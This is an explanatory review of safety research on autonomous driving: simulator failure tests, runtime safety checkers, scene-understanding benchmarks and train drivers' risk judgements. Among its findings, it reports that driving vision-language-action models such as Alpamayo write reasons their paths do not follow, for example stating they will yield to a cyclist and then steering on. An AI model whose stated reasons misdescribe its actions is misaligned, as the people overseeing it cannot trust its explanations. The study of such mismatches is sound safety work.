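Li and colleagues tested four research systems: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, which uses a large language model. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing at a yield sign and at traffic lights. They ran each test five times and compared the results with earlier results for four conventional autopilots, which were Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. The two groups had similar overall failure rates, but the failures differed.

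Conventional and end-to-end systems both did best at merging, although Transfuser and LMDrive sometimes left the road, which no conventional system did. Three end-to-end systems and Autoware failed to change lanes even when it was safe. At yield signs both groups often broke the rules, for example by entering the junction while another car was in it. Three conventional systems waited safely in some tests, but no end-to-end system did.

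In the traffic-light tests, the light turned yellow as the car approached. InterFuser and MILE nearly always got across safely, but both also drove through red lights, so they may have passed only because they ignored the signal. LMDrive ignored red lights too, and sometimes turned right when its route went straight on. Transfuser always stopped, because its top speed of 4 m/s was too low to clear the junction in time. Among the conventional systems, LGSVL's autopilot also did badly.

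The end-to-end systems were also inconsistent. In one merging test, five identical runs of InterFuser produced four outcomes: it waited safely, merged safely, hit the approaching car, and was hit by it. Part of the variation came from the simulator, which could generate different sensor data for the same situation. All four end-to-end systems also failed some tests despite passing harder versions of them. Among the conventional systems, only Apollo did this. Such systems need more tests, because engineers cannot assume that a system that passes a few tests near the boundary is safe in easier situations.

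Li and colleagues also ran the four systems on the CARLA Leaderboard, a widely used closed-loop ranking. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each incident: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, one point more than a car that completes its route and runs two red lights without hitting anyone. The penalties also apply regardless of fault, and cars controlled by the simulator caused 25 of the 104 accidents in normal traffic. Transfuser came second overall, although it caused the most accidents in normal traffic.

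### Oncoming cars

In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues used a model of a careful human driver, developed by the Japanese car industry, to decide which collisions are avoidable. After noticing the danger, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and another 0.75 seconds to apply the brake. Deceleration then rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. At 40 km/h the car travels almost 13 metres before it starts to slow. If this driver can prevent a crash by braking alone, an automated car should be able to as well.

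The researchers tested two manoeuvres in which an oncoming car either made a U-turn across the automated car's path or swerved out of its lane to get round an obstacle. They picked scenarios in which a collision was only just avoidable. For example, if the automated car is travelling at 20 km/h in the second lane from the centre and a car approaching at 10 km/h begins its U-turn, the careful driver stops in time when the other car is 16 metres ahead but not when it is 15 metres ahead.

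Autoware is open-source software with separate modules for perception, planning and control, and companies have used versions of it in commercial taxis and buses. In tests by Tran and colleagues, it crashed in 53 of 144 runs, and six end-to-end systems crashed in 120 of 180. These totals are not directly comparable, because Autoware also drove at speeds up to 40 km/h, which the other systems could not reach. The table shows collisions at 14 km/h, the only speed at which they tested every system.

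| System | U-turn (12 runs) | Swerve (18 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 0 | 5 |
| LAV | 6 | 0 |
| TransFuser | 1 | 18 |
| InterFuser | 6 | 17 |
| Latent TransFuser | 6 | 18 |
| Late Fusion | 6 | 18 |
| Geometric Fusion | 6 | 18 |

At this speed, the best end-to-end system, LAV, did about as well as Autoware overall. It never hit a swerving car, but it hit every U-turning car when it was driving in the second lane from the centre. The other five end-to-end systems crashed in 19 to 24 of their 30 runs. All six are research systems from about 2021 to 2023, and they ran in a different simulator from Autoware, so the table is weak evidence about what companies run on public roads today.

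Autoware's results got much worse with speed. Between 20 and 40 km/h it crashed in 9 of 60 U-turn runs and 39 of 54 swerve runs, and in some of the other runs it avoided a crash by only a few hundredths of a second. It usually detected the oncoming car and located it fairly accurately, but misjudged its speed, its shape and above all where it was going (a failure of what Endsley calls projection). In one crash, Autoware predicted 1.7 seconds before impact that the U-turning car would drive diagonally across several lanes and off the road, and did not correct this until 0.7 seconds before impact.

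### A learned planner with a checker

Engineers can combine the two approaches by having a learned planner propose a path and a runtime checker accept or override it. In the Simplex pattern, the checker switches control to a simpler backup when the proposal is unsafe, then returns control to the learned planner once the danger has passed. This design is attractive because the learned planner handles ordinary driving, while the safety argument can rest on the checker and the backup, which engineers can analyse.

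The checker must act while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe, so at each step it must determine whether that would still be true if the planner stayed in control for one more step.

A very simple checker can prevent many collisions. Tran and colleagues added one to Autoware that made an emergency stop whenever the time to collision with a detected object fell below two seconds. In the tested scenarios, which included all of Autoware's crashes, collisions fell from 53 in 102 runs to 3 in 102. The researchers had chosen situations that braking alone could resolve, which favoured the checker. They did not test how often it would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

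In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues describe a more elaborate design for end-to-end models. ARGUS predicts the movements of the car and everything around it for the next three seconds and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling. If the danger persists over several checks, a backup takes control. It plans a route around obstacles and sets the speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that beat the learned planners in 2023. The end-to-end model regains control after several consecutive checks find no danger (20 in one of the settings tested).

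The researchers tried ARGUS with three end-to-end models and with Apollo. The table lists driving scores out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes with staged hazards, and on 20 longer, harder routes.

| System | Bench2Drive, alone | Bench2Drive, with ARGUS | Long routes, alone | Long routes, with ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.3 | 60.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| UniAD | 44.6 | 68.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
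| VAD | 43.3 | 67.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Apollo (conventional) | 37.2 | 60.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Wang and colleagues report that ARGUS raised the end-to-end models' driving score by 150.30 per cent on average. This figure is the mean of a 54 per cent gain on Bench2Drive and a 247 per cent gain on the long routes. The Bench2Drive figure is the better guide, because scores on the long routes only rose from below 1 to about 2, and no system completed a long route without a violation.

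They also report that ARGUS prevented 64.38 per cent of violations, averaged across collisions, missed stop signals and stalling. Collisions on Bench2Drive fell by 51 per cent, which still left between four and just over five per kilometre on these very hazardous routes. About a third of the takeovers were unnecessary. ARGUS intervened before about 94 per cent of violations, so the many remaining collisions suggest that the backup often acted too late or did the wrong thing.

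DriveSafer puts the safety check inside the planner. Sural and Rajkumar trained DiffusionDrive with extra penalties for leaving the road, getting too close to others and moving jerkily. While driving, the system also generates variants of the planner's preferred path with small changes in heading, speed and sideways position, and picks the safest. It has no separate backup, so if every candidate is dangerous, the car still follows one of them.

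The number of NAVSIM scenes in which the planner scored zero fell from 653 to 340, out of 12,146. Sural and Rajkumar call these catastrophic failures, because the car hits something, leaves the road or goes the wrong way. Most of the gain came from keeping the car on the road, as failures of that kind fell from 448 to 154. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. A map shows where the road is, so a rule against leaving it is easy to check, whereas avoiding a collision requires predicting what other people will do.

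InterFuser is further evidence that a system isn't safe just because it includes a safety check. Its built-in safety module adjusts the car's speed to allow for nearby vehicles and obstacles and where they might move. InterFuser had the best Leaderboard scores of the four systems that Li and colleagues tested, but it crashed in 23 of its 30 runs against oncoming cars.

### What a checker cannot catch

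A checker cannot act on an object that perception has missed. Suppose a planner fails to brake for a person in 100 of 10,000 encounters, and in ten of those failures the person is missing from the list of detected objects. A checker that uses the same list and applies its rules perfectly can prevent 90 of the failures. The other ten remain, so better rules cannot bring the failure rate below one in 1,000.

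The checker that Tran and colleagues added to Autoware has this limit because it relies on Autoware's own object detection. ARGUS uses a separate network to build its picture of the surroundings, but that network and the planner both depend on the car's cameras, so they can still fail together. Building this picture also took about 0.37 seconds per frame, during which a car at 20 m/s travels more than seven metres.

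Wang and colleagues measured how much perception mattered by giving ARGUS exact information from the simulator. This eliminated missed stop signals, but collisions on Bench2Drive fell only slightly more, by 57 per cent instead of 51. Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, but the checker's forecasts are also crude. For example, it assumes that pedestrians will keep their current speed and direction.

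That assumption is a problem on a station platform. If someone were standing still at the edge, ARGUS would predict that they would still be there three seconds later. It enlarges each pedestrian's outline by half to allow for errors, but it has no rule for a person who looks likely to step off. A learned planner might recognise the danger from the person's posture, but if it doesn't, the checker won't correct the mistake.

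ARGUS comes with a proof that the vehicle stays safe, but the proof covers only the three hazards on its list and assumes that perception is accurate and that the car moves as the model predicts. The backup's settings include a braking rate of 20 m/s², more than twice what an ordinary car can achieve, so engineers would have to change the settings before using the backup on a real road.

A checker can override a planner's caution when the checker's rules do not cover the hazard. ARGUS treats a car as stalled if it has stopped anywhere other than at a stop signal, and after a while the backup takes over and tries to get it moving. This helps when a planner is stuck behind a parked van. But a learned planner might stop because the road ahead is wet concrete, and the backup would drive into it if the checker did not detect the concrete as an obstacle.

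### What simulators leave out

Simulated road users are much simpler than real ones. *SHRED* (2026) points out that pedestrians, cyclists and cars in Gigaflow all use the same vehicle model, and *TerraZero* adds that all of Gigaflow's maps were synthetic. SHRED instead gives each type of road user its own way of moving and its own rewards. In Tran and colleagues' simulations, oncoming cars followed fixed paths at constant speed and did not respond to the automated car, whereas a real driver who had misjudged a U-turn might brake or speed up. None of these simulations includes a drunk passenger on a platform or a child chasing a ball unless someone programs that behaviour.

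Simulating detailed sensor data takes a lot of computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a trade-off between simulator speed and realism, and notes that earlier self-play drivers learned from simplified scene data rather than camera images. Its researchers trained a model on simulated images by combining self-play with DAgger, because reinforcement learning would have needed too much practice to train a network of that size. Their simulator still gives up some realism to stay fast. Glare, spray and partly hidden faces are among the hardest details to reproduce, and they matter a great deal for judging what a person will do.

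A simulator can also cover only a few types of event. The Leaderboard stages ten types of dangerous situation, which its designers selected from 37 that the American road safety regulator had catalogued. All four sets of routes that Li and colleagues used omitted one of the ten, in which a car must pass a stopped vehicle while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The ten types do not include downed power lines or wet concrete.

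## Tests of whether models understand a hazardous scene

When a planner fails to brake for someone at the edge of the road, its driving score does not show why. The system may have missed the person, detected them without recognising that they were about to step out, or recognised the danger and still planned a path straight ahead. A better camera can help in the first case but not in the last. Researchers have therefore begun to test scene understanding separately from driving.

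### Questions, video clips and edited scenes

The most common method is to ask models questions about recorded scenes. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a test for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. DriveBench has 20,498 questions about 19,200 camera frames. The questions cover what is in the scene, what will happen next, what the car should do and why.

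Learner drivers in Britain take a test in which they watch video clips and click when a hazard starts to develop, with earlier clicks scoring more. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) applies a similar idea to models, using 523 scenarios in which a cue precedes the hazard. In the largest group, 153 scenarios, a road user is hidden, but the road layout or another driver's reaction suggests that someone is there. The median time from the first cue to the visible hazard is 1.63 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 23 metres in that time, so a driver who notices the cue has a considerable advantage.

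Unfamiliar objects need their own tests, because a detector trained on a fixed list of classes has no label for them. COOOL is a collection of dashcam clips with many such hazards. *Vision and Language* (2026) tests a hazard alarm on these clips. The alarm uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, to compare each frame with captions describing hazards and with a caption such as "normal driving scene". The difference between the two scores is the alarm signal. The paper evaluates the alarm by dividing the time when the alarm and the labelled hazard overlap by the total time that either covers.

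This score penalises late alarms too little. Suppose a hazard lasts from second 5 to second 9 of a clip. An alarm from second 4 to second 9 scores 0.80, and one from second 6 to second 9 scores 0.75. The scores are close, but a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in the two seconds between the starts of the alarms.

An alarm of this kind may also respond to something other than the hazard. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) examined a CLIP safety score in simulated control tasks. The score shifted before a collision, but the shift was stronger when hazards were far away and did not appear with captions that named collisions. Most of the shift came from what the captions had in common. An agent trained with such a score may improve without perceiving hazards.

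The most informative tests change one thing in a scene and leave the rest unchanged. If a model brakes for a cyclist, it should not brake once researchers erase the cyclist from the images. Image-editing software now makes such tests practical with real photographs, although an edit can leave traces that a model reacts to.

Few of these tests offer a good comparison with human drivers. The first human participants in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) were three specialists (a researcher in autonomous systems, a computer vision student and an automotive engineer), so their results cannot establish how well ordinary drivers would do.

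### Telling a cause from a bystander

Suppose a car approaches a green light, with a pedestrian waiting by the crossing and a van parked on the verge. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) classes the light as "active" because the car would behave differently without it. The pedestrian is "dormant" because they do not affect the car now but could within half a second, by a single movement. The van is a "distractor", visible but irrelevant. A person waiting on a station platform is dormant in much the same sense, but a train driver has to think much further ahead than half a second.

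The benchmark has 7,285 questions about 850 real scenes in Boston and Singapore. The questions cover which objects matter, what would happen if one of them changed, and whether the car would have acted the same way if something had been different. A language model drafted the scene descriptions, and people corrected 46 per cent of them. In a later check of 365 questions, about 0.8 per cent of the answers were wrong.

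Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones, most with around eight billion parameters. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, whereas guessing would score 45.8 per cent. It scored 70.2 per cent on dormant objects, and the average for all 13 models was 48.5 per cent. The researchers did not compare the models with human drivers, but the low error rate in their check suggests that a careful person could answer nearly all the questions.

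Training a model to drive made it worse at these questions. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, 34 points below Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model it is built on. OpenREAD, built on another general model, lost only two points. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards used in training. Models lost most when the reward tied their reasoning to familiar driving paths, and least when it graded their answers separately. The driving models also tended to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes, while the general models more often dismissed objects that mattered.

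The answer format may explain part of the drop. The scoring program looked for "yes", "no" or a letter and counted anything else as wrong, which penalises a model trained to write driving explanations. Poor understanding alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a score below chance. However, two other language models also graded the written reasoning and gave Alpamayo-1.5 only 0.71 out of 2, compared with 1.19 for Cosmos-Reason-2.

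The models' question scores had little correlation with the errors in their driving paths (−0.1 across the 13 models), though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. When researchers described a change, such as a light turning red, some models kept their original path, some swerved wildly and some simply stopped.

### Answering without the picture

A model can answer many driving questions correctly without using visual input. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) reports that about 78.6 per cent of the correct answers in one DriveBench task are "going straight". A model that always gave this answer would appear fairly competent without detecting any hazards.

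DriveBench tests models under 17 conditions: with clear images, with 15 kinds of image corruption, and with no image. If a model's score barely drops when the image is removed, its answers must come mainly from the wording of the question and from what usually happens on roads. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises the finding as showing that models depend considerably on such language-based expectations when images are poor. The models often still gave plausible answers, which is dangerous because a reader cannot tell from the answer that the camera contributed nothing.

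Newer benchmarks test models in more realistic conditions. USB applies 20 disturbances to scenes on unstructured roads and grades the model's reasoning as well as its decision. AWDB uses video of real winter driving, and ObsDriveBench combines camera, lidar and radar data from real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Real weather is a better test than artificial noise because it also changes how other road users behave and how well tyres grip.

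### A shortcut that recordings reward

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not the reason for it. The brake indicator in de Haan and colleagues' example of causal confusion is one such cue.

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) documented a shortcut in Impromptu-VLA, a driving model with three billion parameters. At each step the model receives one image from the front camera and a text description of the car's motion over the past three seconds. When the researchers removed the image, the model's average path error against recorded driving rose only from 31.1 to 33.3 centimetres.

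This is possible because a model can match most recordings closely by extending the car's recent motion. A car that has been travelling at 10 m/s for three seconds, for example, will usually cover about 30 metres in the next three. Like repeating the previous action, this shortcut fails in an emergency, such as when a stationary vehicle blocks the road.

He and colleagues also tested the model in closed-loop emergencies built from real scenes. Removing the image lowered its safety score by 14.6 per cent, about twice the relative change in the open-loop error. In one run, the model slowed for a stationary vehicle with the image but drove on without it, so the camera influenced its driving. But even with clear images it crashed in 76.6 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 79.3 per cent without images.

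These results come from one small model, and its failures with clear images show that it lacked skill as well as relying on a shortcut. The seven-billion-parameter version of the same model answered 69.3 per cent of questions correctly in the tests by Chembu and colleagues, the highest score of any driving model. The two sizes may behave differently, but the contrast suggests that a model's answers to questions are weak evidence of how it uses a camera when it drives.

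### What happens when the image gets worse

Rain, glare or a dirty lens usually degrades an image without removing it, which can be more harmful than losing it entirely. When He and colleagues cut the image's resolution by 90 per cent, the model's safety score fell by 31.5 per cent, more than twice the drop with no image. The open-loop error rose by only 2.6 per cent, so a developer who relied on recordings would have missed the problem. The safety score is noisy. Rearranging large blocks of the image raised it by 8 per cent, perhaps because the scrambled scene made the model drive more cautiously.

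In a modular system, engineers can check the list of detected objects before it reaches the planner. An end-to-end model may pass errors on in forms that are harder to inspect. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis of May 2026, traced such errors through UniAD and ST-P3, two end-to-end systems that produce some intermediate outputs. It tested them under 24 conditions, including bad weather, poor lighting, distorted images and failed sensors. Its risk measure combined how soon an incident would happen, how close the car would come and how severe the impact would be.

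When cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 produced noisy detections of objects that did not exist. An empty list of detections gives a planner the same input as an empty road, so a car with UniAD might drive on. False objects might cause sudden braking or swerving. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes a related weakness in which perception networks can be highly confident about physically impossible objects, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air. A runtime checker would have to detect the camera failure for UniAD and reject implausible objects for ST-P3.

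The thesis also tests a separate model that uses these intermediate outputs to predict how much the risk has risen. The outputs of the earliest processing stages were the most useful. A model trained on severe conditions also worked in milder ones, but one trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones. Developers who collect data only in light rain therefore cannot rely on such a model to warn of rising risk in a storm. A reliable warning would be especially valuable on a train, which can respond to poor vision by slowing down.

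### Driving models that write out a reason

Some vision-language-action models, such as Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), now write a reason before they produce a path. Alpamayo-R1 takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then writes a short "chain of causation", such as that the car should slow because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. A second network, the action decoder, then generates a path for about the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about two metres.

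Nvidia first trained the model to imitate recorded driving paired with written reasons, many of which other models had generated. It then used reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the first, another AI model graded each reason from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. For the second, a rule-based program gave 1 if the path matched the steering and speed decision in the reason, and 0 otherwise. The third rewarded closeness to the expert's path and penalized collisions and jerky movement.

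Nvidia reports that reinforcement learning improved the agreement between Alpamayo-R1's written reasons and its planned paths by 37 per cent. Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths, and it had 25 per cent fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation. Training with written reasons may therefore help a model drive.

A written reason could also supply the readable danger rating that end-to-end models often lack. If the model wrote "pedestrian about to step out" whenever it detected that danger, engineers could check the statement against the scene. But this works only if the path depends on the statement. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo's action decoder uses the language model's internal record of the images, the past motion and the written reason together. The path therefore might not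 depend on the reason at all.

### Whether the stated reason determines the path

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a model's written reason affects the path it produces. They let each model write its reason, replaced that text while keeping the images the same, and had the model produce a path from the new version. For example, they swapped left and right in "nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". Because any change of wording might shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase.

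The table gives the average change in the path, in metres, for three models on the same real driving events. The last row gives the change when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decision rewritten as its opposite | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
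| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's output changed more when the text was removed than when the text gave the wrong decision, so the presence of a reason mattered more than its content. A fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly on another dataset. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the content, but its largest response was only a fifth of the change from blanking the cameras. A small response can be appropriate, because a safe planner should rely on the cameras if somebody inserts a false reason. But when the response is small, the written reason cannot fully explain why the car acted.

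Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's unedited reason with its own path. AutoVLA wrote that it would move left or right in 202 scenes, and its path ended on the stated side in 187 of them. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 such scenes, slightly less than the half expected by chance. The end point is a crude measure, because a car that moves slightly left around an obstacle on a right-hand bend still finishes to the right. However, such bends would have to be very common to explain all of the mismatch.

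In a further test, the researchers erased the object that the model had given as its reason. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. The planned paths did not always change to match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to "nudge right" around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote "nudge left" because of another vehicle, but its path hardly changed.

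In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 real German driving scenes, and had another AI model judge the responses. The driving model Alpamayo-1.5 gave a written reason that responded appropriately to the hazard in 16.9 per cent of cases, and its path did so in 15.4 per cent. Both did so for the same reason in 4.6 per cent. In one scene, the model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

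In about 12 per cent of cases, the model recognised the hazard in words, but its path did not match. Theodoridis and colleagues found the same fault in some of the models they tested. In at least 72 per cent of cases, the model responded in neither words nor path, so failing to act on a recognised hazard was not the main problem. The test cannot show how often the model missed the hazard in those cases and how often it saw the hazard without grasping the danger. Foutter and colleagues caution that none of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so the percentages do not measure how often the models would fail on a real road.

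### Why one correct answer is not enough

Large general-purpose models see and reason much better than the small models in these driving tests, but they are not fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

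The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants. They scored 100 per cent when a success on any of four tries was enough, so they could solve the problems but not every time. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the error rates are probably higher than on easy questions in general.

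The consistent score is the one that matters for a vehicle, because a vehicle meets a hazard once and nobody is there to pick its best answer. A system that misjudged 3 per cent of pedestrians would misjudge three a day if it passed a hundred a day. If its errors were random and independent, taking the majority answer from three looks would cut the error rate to about 0.3 per cent, but looking again would not help if it always failed on the same scenes.

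Test results are also weaker evidence when a model responds inconsistently to close variants of a scene. A model may recognise a child in a red coat but not the same child in a grey one, so passing the first test is little evidence that it would pass the second. Li and colleagues found the same problem in closed-loop tests, where end-to-end systems failed easier versions of tests they had passed.

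### Which failures are shrinking

Failures to grasp the meaning of a scene seem to be shrinking fastest in large general models. In Humanity's First Exam, 73 per cent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception rather than in reasoning or language. Giving models more time to reason also reduced errors on text and symbols far more than on images. The exam did not test driving, but a model may fail to see a ball rolling into the road even if it can explain why the ball matters.

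This progress does not automatically reach vehicles. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that a driving model has to respond quickly while running on a limited onboard computer. Developers therefore use smaller models, and Chembu and colleagues found that training these models to drive can remove some of the understanding they started with.

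Visual errors are declining more slowly. The best general models now answer most easy visual questions correctly, but most of their remaining errors are visual, and longer reasoning does not recover a detail the model missed. In a vehicle, other sensors such as radar and lidar can compensate for some of these errors. They can detect that something is there in the dark, but they reveal little about a person's face or intentions.

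The evidence on whether models recognise a hazard without acting on it is mixed. The path was more sensitive to the meaning of the reason in Alpamayo-1.5, which had additional reinforcement learning, than in Alpamayo-R1. But the share of paths that ended on the stated side stayed near half, at 49 per cent for Alpamayo-R1 and 46 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5.

To reduce this failure, Foutter and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a planner's description of the scene, reason, decision and path agreed, then used those judgements as a reward in training the planner. The share of fully consistent outputs on ordinary German roads rose from 28 to 61 per cent. Training for path accuracy alone reached 43 per cent, with paths about 4 per cent closer to the recordings. When hazards were inserted, the planner's reason and path both responded in five of 66 scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three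 (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo-1.5.

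## Studies of how train drivers judge the risk of collision

A train driver passing through a station sees dozens of people who could step onto the track but almost never do. Müller and Schmidt studied how drivers pick out the ones to worry about. Earlier research had mostly measured where drivers look or how soon they notice an object, and had reported drivers' interpretations of what they saw only as anecdotes.

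The 33 drivers in the study had between 1 and 45 years of experience. Each looked at 15 still images of the view from a train. Eight showed people, four showed objects and three showed both. For each image, an interviewer asked how dangerous the situation was, why, what would make it more or less dangerous, and how ambiguous it was. Müller and Schmidt chose still images because a driver watching a video would see that somebody was walking and might not think to mention it.

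### What the drivers talked about

The interviews produced 11,741 statements about risk, or about 24 per driver for each image. Of these, 39.8 per cent were about people and 18.5 per cent were about objects and animals. Most of the rest were about the context, such as the train's speed, the type of track, the light and the weather. The table breaks down the statements about people.

| Topic | Example | Share of all statements (per cent) |
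|---|---|---|
| Identity | a child, a track worker | 9.6 |
| Mental states | cannot hear the train | 7.1 |
| Location | behind the safety line | 6.9 |
| Movement | walking towards the track | 5.9 |
| Action | waiting for a train | 5.2 |
| Physical features | wearing a safety vest | 4.9 |

Identity, location and movement, which a perception system can in principle supply, together made up 56 per cent of what drivers said about people. Another 31 per cent concerned actions and mental states, which a driver has to infer. For objects and animals, identity alone made up 42 per cent of the statements. A good detector therefore comes closer to a driver's assessment of a fallen tree than of a person.

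Drivers often considered what track workers knew, but rarely what they felt or intended. When judging other people, they often considered feelings or intentions and rarely knowledge. The image that prompted the most statements about intentions showed an empty pram on the track, with nobody in sight.

The average danger ratings ranged from 1.9 out of ten for the platform with waiting passengers to 8.1 for a fallen tree on the track. The person between the rails averaged 7.9. Another image showed someone in a hood standing alone at the end of a platform and staring at the track. Several drivers discussed suicide when they saw it, but its average rating was only 2.2. Müller and Schmidt did not analyse the ratings, because a still image does not show the train's speed and each driver had to assume one. Those assumptions could explain the small gap between 1.9 and 2.2, but probably not the gap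 between 1.9 and 7.9.

### Rules, images and outside knowledge

In their explanations, the drivers usually inferred something they could not see from something visible. A safety vest suggested that the wearer knew the danger, and a worker's raised hand meant that the worker had seen the train and would stay clear. In the rain, a hooded child facing away from the train might not see or hear it. One driver explained that the empty pram was dangerous because "where there's a pram, there's a mother", and she would run to save it when the train came.

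The table sorts seven inferences by what a machine would need to make them.

| Inference | Could engineers write it as a rule? | Could a model learn it from images? | Knowledge from outside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker with a raised hand will stay clear | Yes, once a classifier recognises the gesture | Yes | Little |
| A child turned away has not noticed the train | Partly, using age and direction of gaze | Yes, with enough examples | Little |
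| A hood in bright sunshine may mean suicidal intent | Yes, but with many false alarms | Only with records of very rare events | Helpful |
| Someone alone on a platform is suspicious if no train is due | Yes | No | Timetable |
| A tree that has leaned for months will not fall today | Roughly | Not from one image | Earlier journeys |
| An empty pram means a parent may appear | Only if somebody thinks of prams | Perhaps | Everyday experience |
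| Bathers cross the line near a lake in summer | Yes, as a note on a map | No | Local habits and season |

Some of the outside knowledge is easy to provide. A railway already has the timetable, and a train with cameras could compare a tree with how it looked in last month's recording. Other knowledge exists only in drivers' heads. Müller and Schmidt give the example of walkers who leave a path at a certain time of year to pick mushrooms.

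Müller and Schmidt conclude that "all simple rules fail". A rule that small objects are harmless fails for a small yellow object on the rail, which some drivers took for a brake shoe that could derail the train. A rule that more people means more danger fails for the crowded platform, which had the lowest risk rating. Adding exceptions for the timetable, the person's position and the hood soon makes the rule absurd, and it still does not cover the next case. This is a good argument against using hand-written rules for the whole judgement, but single cues such as the raised hand and the timetable can still make useful rules.

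They are also sceptical about learning, because an image does not show that a person cannot see the train, and drivers infer this from everyday experience that AI systems lack. This objection now looks too strong, because general vision-language models learn from text as well as images, and plenty of text connects prams with parents. A model also does not need the label "cannot see the train" if it has enough recordings of what people in that position did next.

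However, such recordings are scarce. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, surveyed 68 drivers in Serbia with an average of 21.7 years' experience. The drivers reported 255 near misses and 53 collisions with people, though many of the figures were estimates from memory. This is about one near miss per driver every six years. At that rate, a thousand drivers would have about 170 near misses a year, spread across different kinds of people, places and weather. Researchers also tend to stage and film obstacles on quiet branch lines or in yards, so a model may learn to associate danger with those surroundings.

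### Stated reasons and accurate judgements

The interviews show what drivers say they consider, but nobody knows how often their judgements would have been right, because the images had no known outcomes to check them against. Drivers sometimes drew different conclusions from the same cue, and Müller and Schmidt say it is an open question whether most inferences about mental states are valid. Drivers may also use cues they cannot put into words, or mention cues they would have no time to use at speed.

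The shares in the first table should be read with similar caution. Drivers would have made fewer statements about people if the scenes had shown fewer people. The questions prompted drivers to imagine changes, so "the person could walk towards the tracks" may be a forecast or just an answer to the question. Drivers may also not mention factors that matter in every scene, such as the train's speed, because they seem too obvious.

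Even a valid cue may be too weak to justify braking. Suppose one waiting passenger in 100,000 intends to enter the track, and half of those passengers wear a hood in sunshine, compared with one in 100 of the others. A passenger wearing a hood is then about 50 times as likely as the average passenger to intend to enter the track, but only about one in 2,000 does, so almost every emergency stop for a hood would be unnecessary. A driver can reasonably watch that person or sound the horn instead.

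According to Rosić and colleagues, train drivers who see a track worker in the train's path usually just sound the horn, even at short range, because they expect a trained person to move. For a small child, they start braking from far away. Emergency braking is also dangerous because it can cause a derailment.

### How people judge a detector's misses

People who assess a detection system may judge danger without intending to. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three experiments, each with 33 members of the public. Participants watched 48 sequences of ten railway images, in which Müller had placed red patches by hand to mark the people an AI system had supposedly detected. Müller told participants that the system's only task was to find people and that it could not assess risk. They then rated its performance from 0 to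 100.

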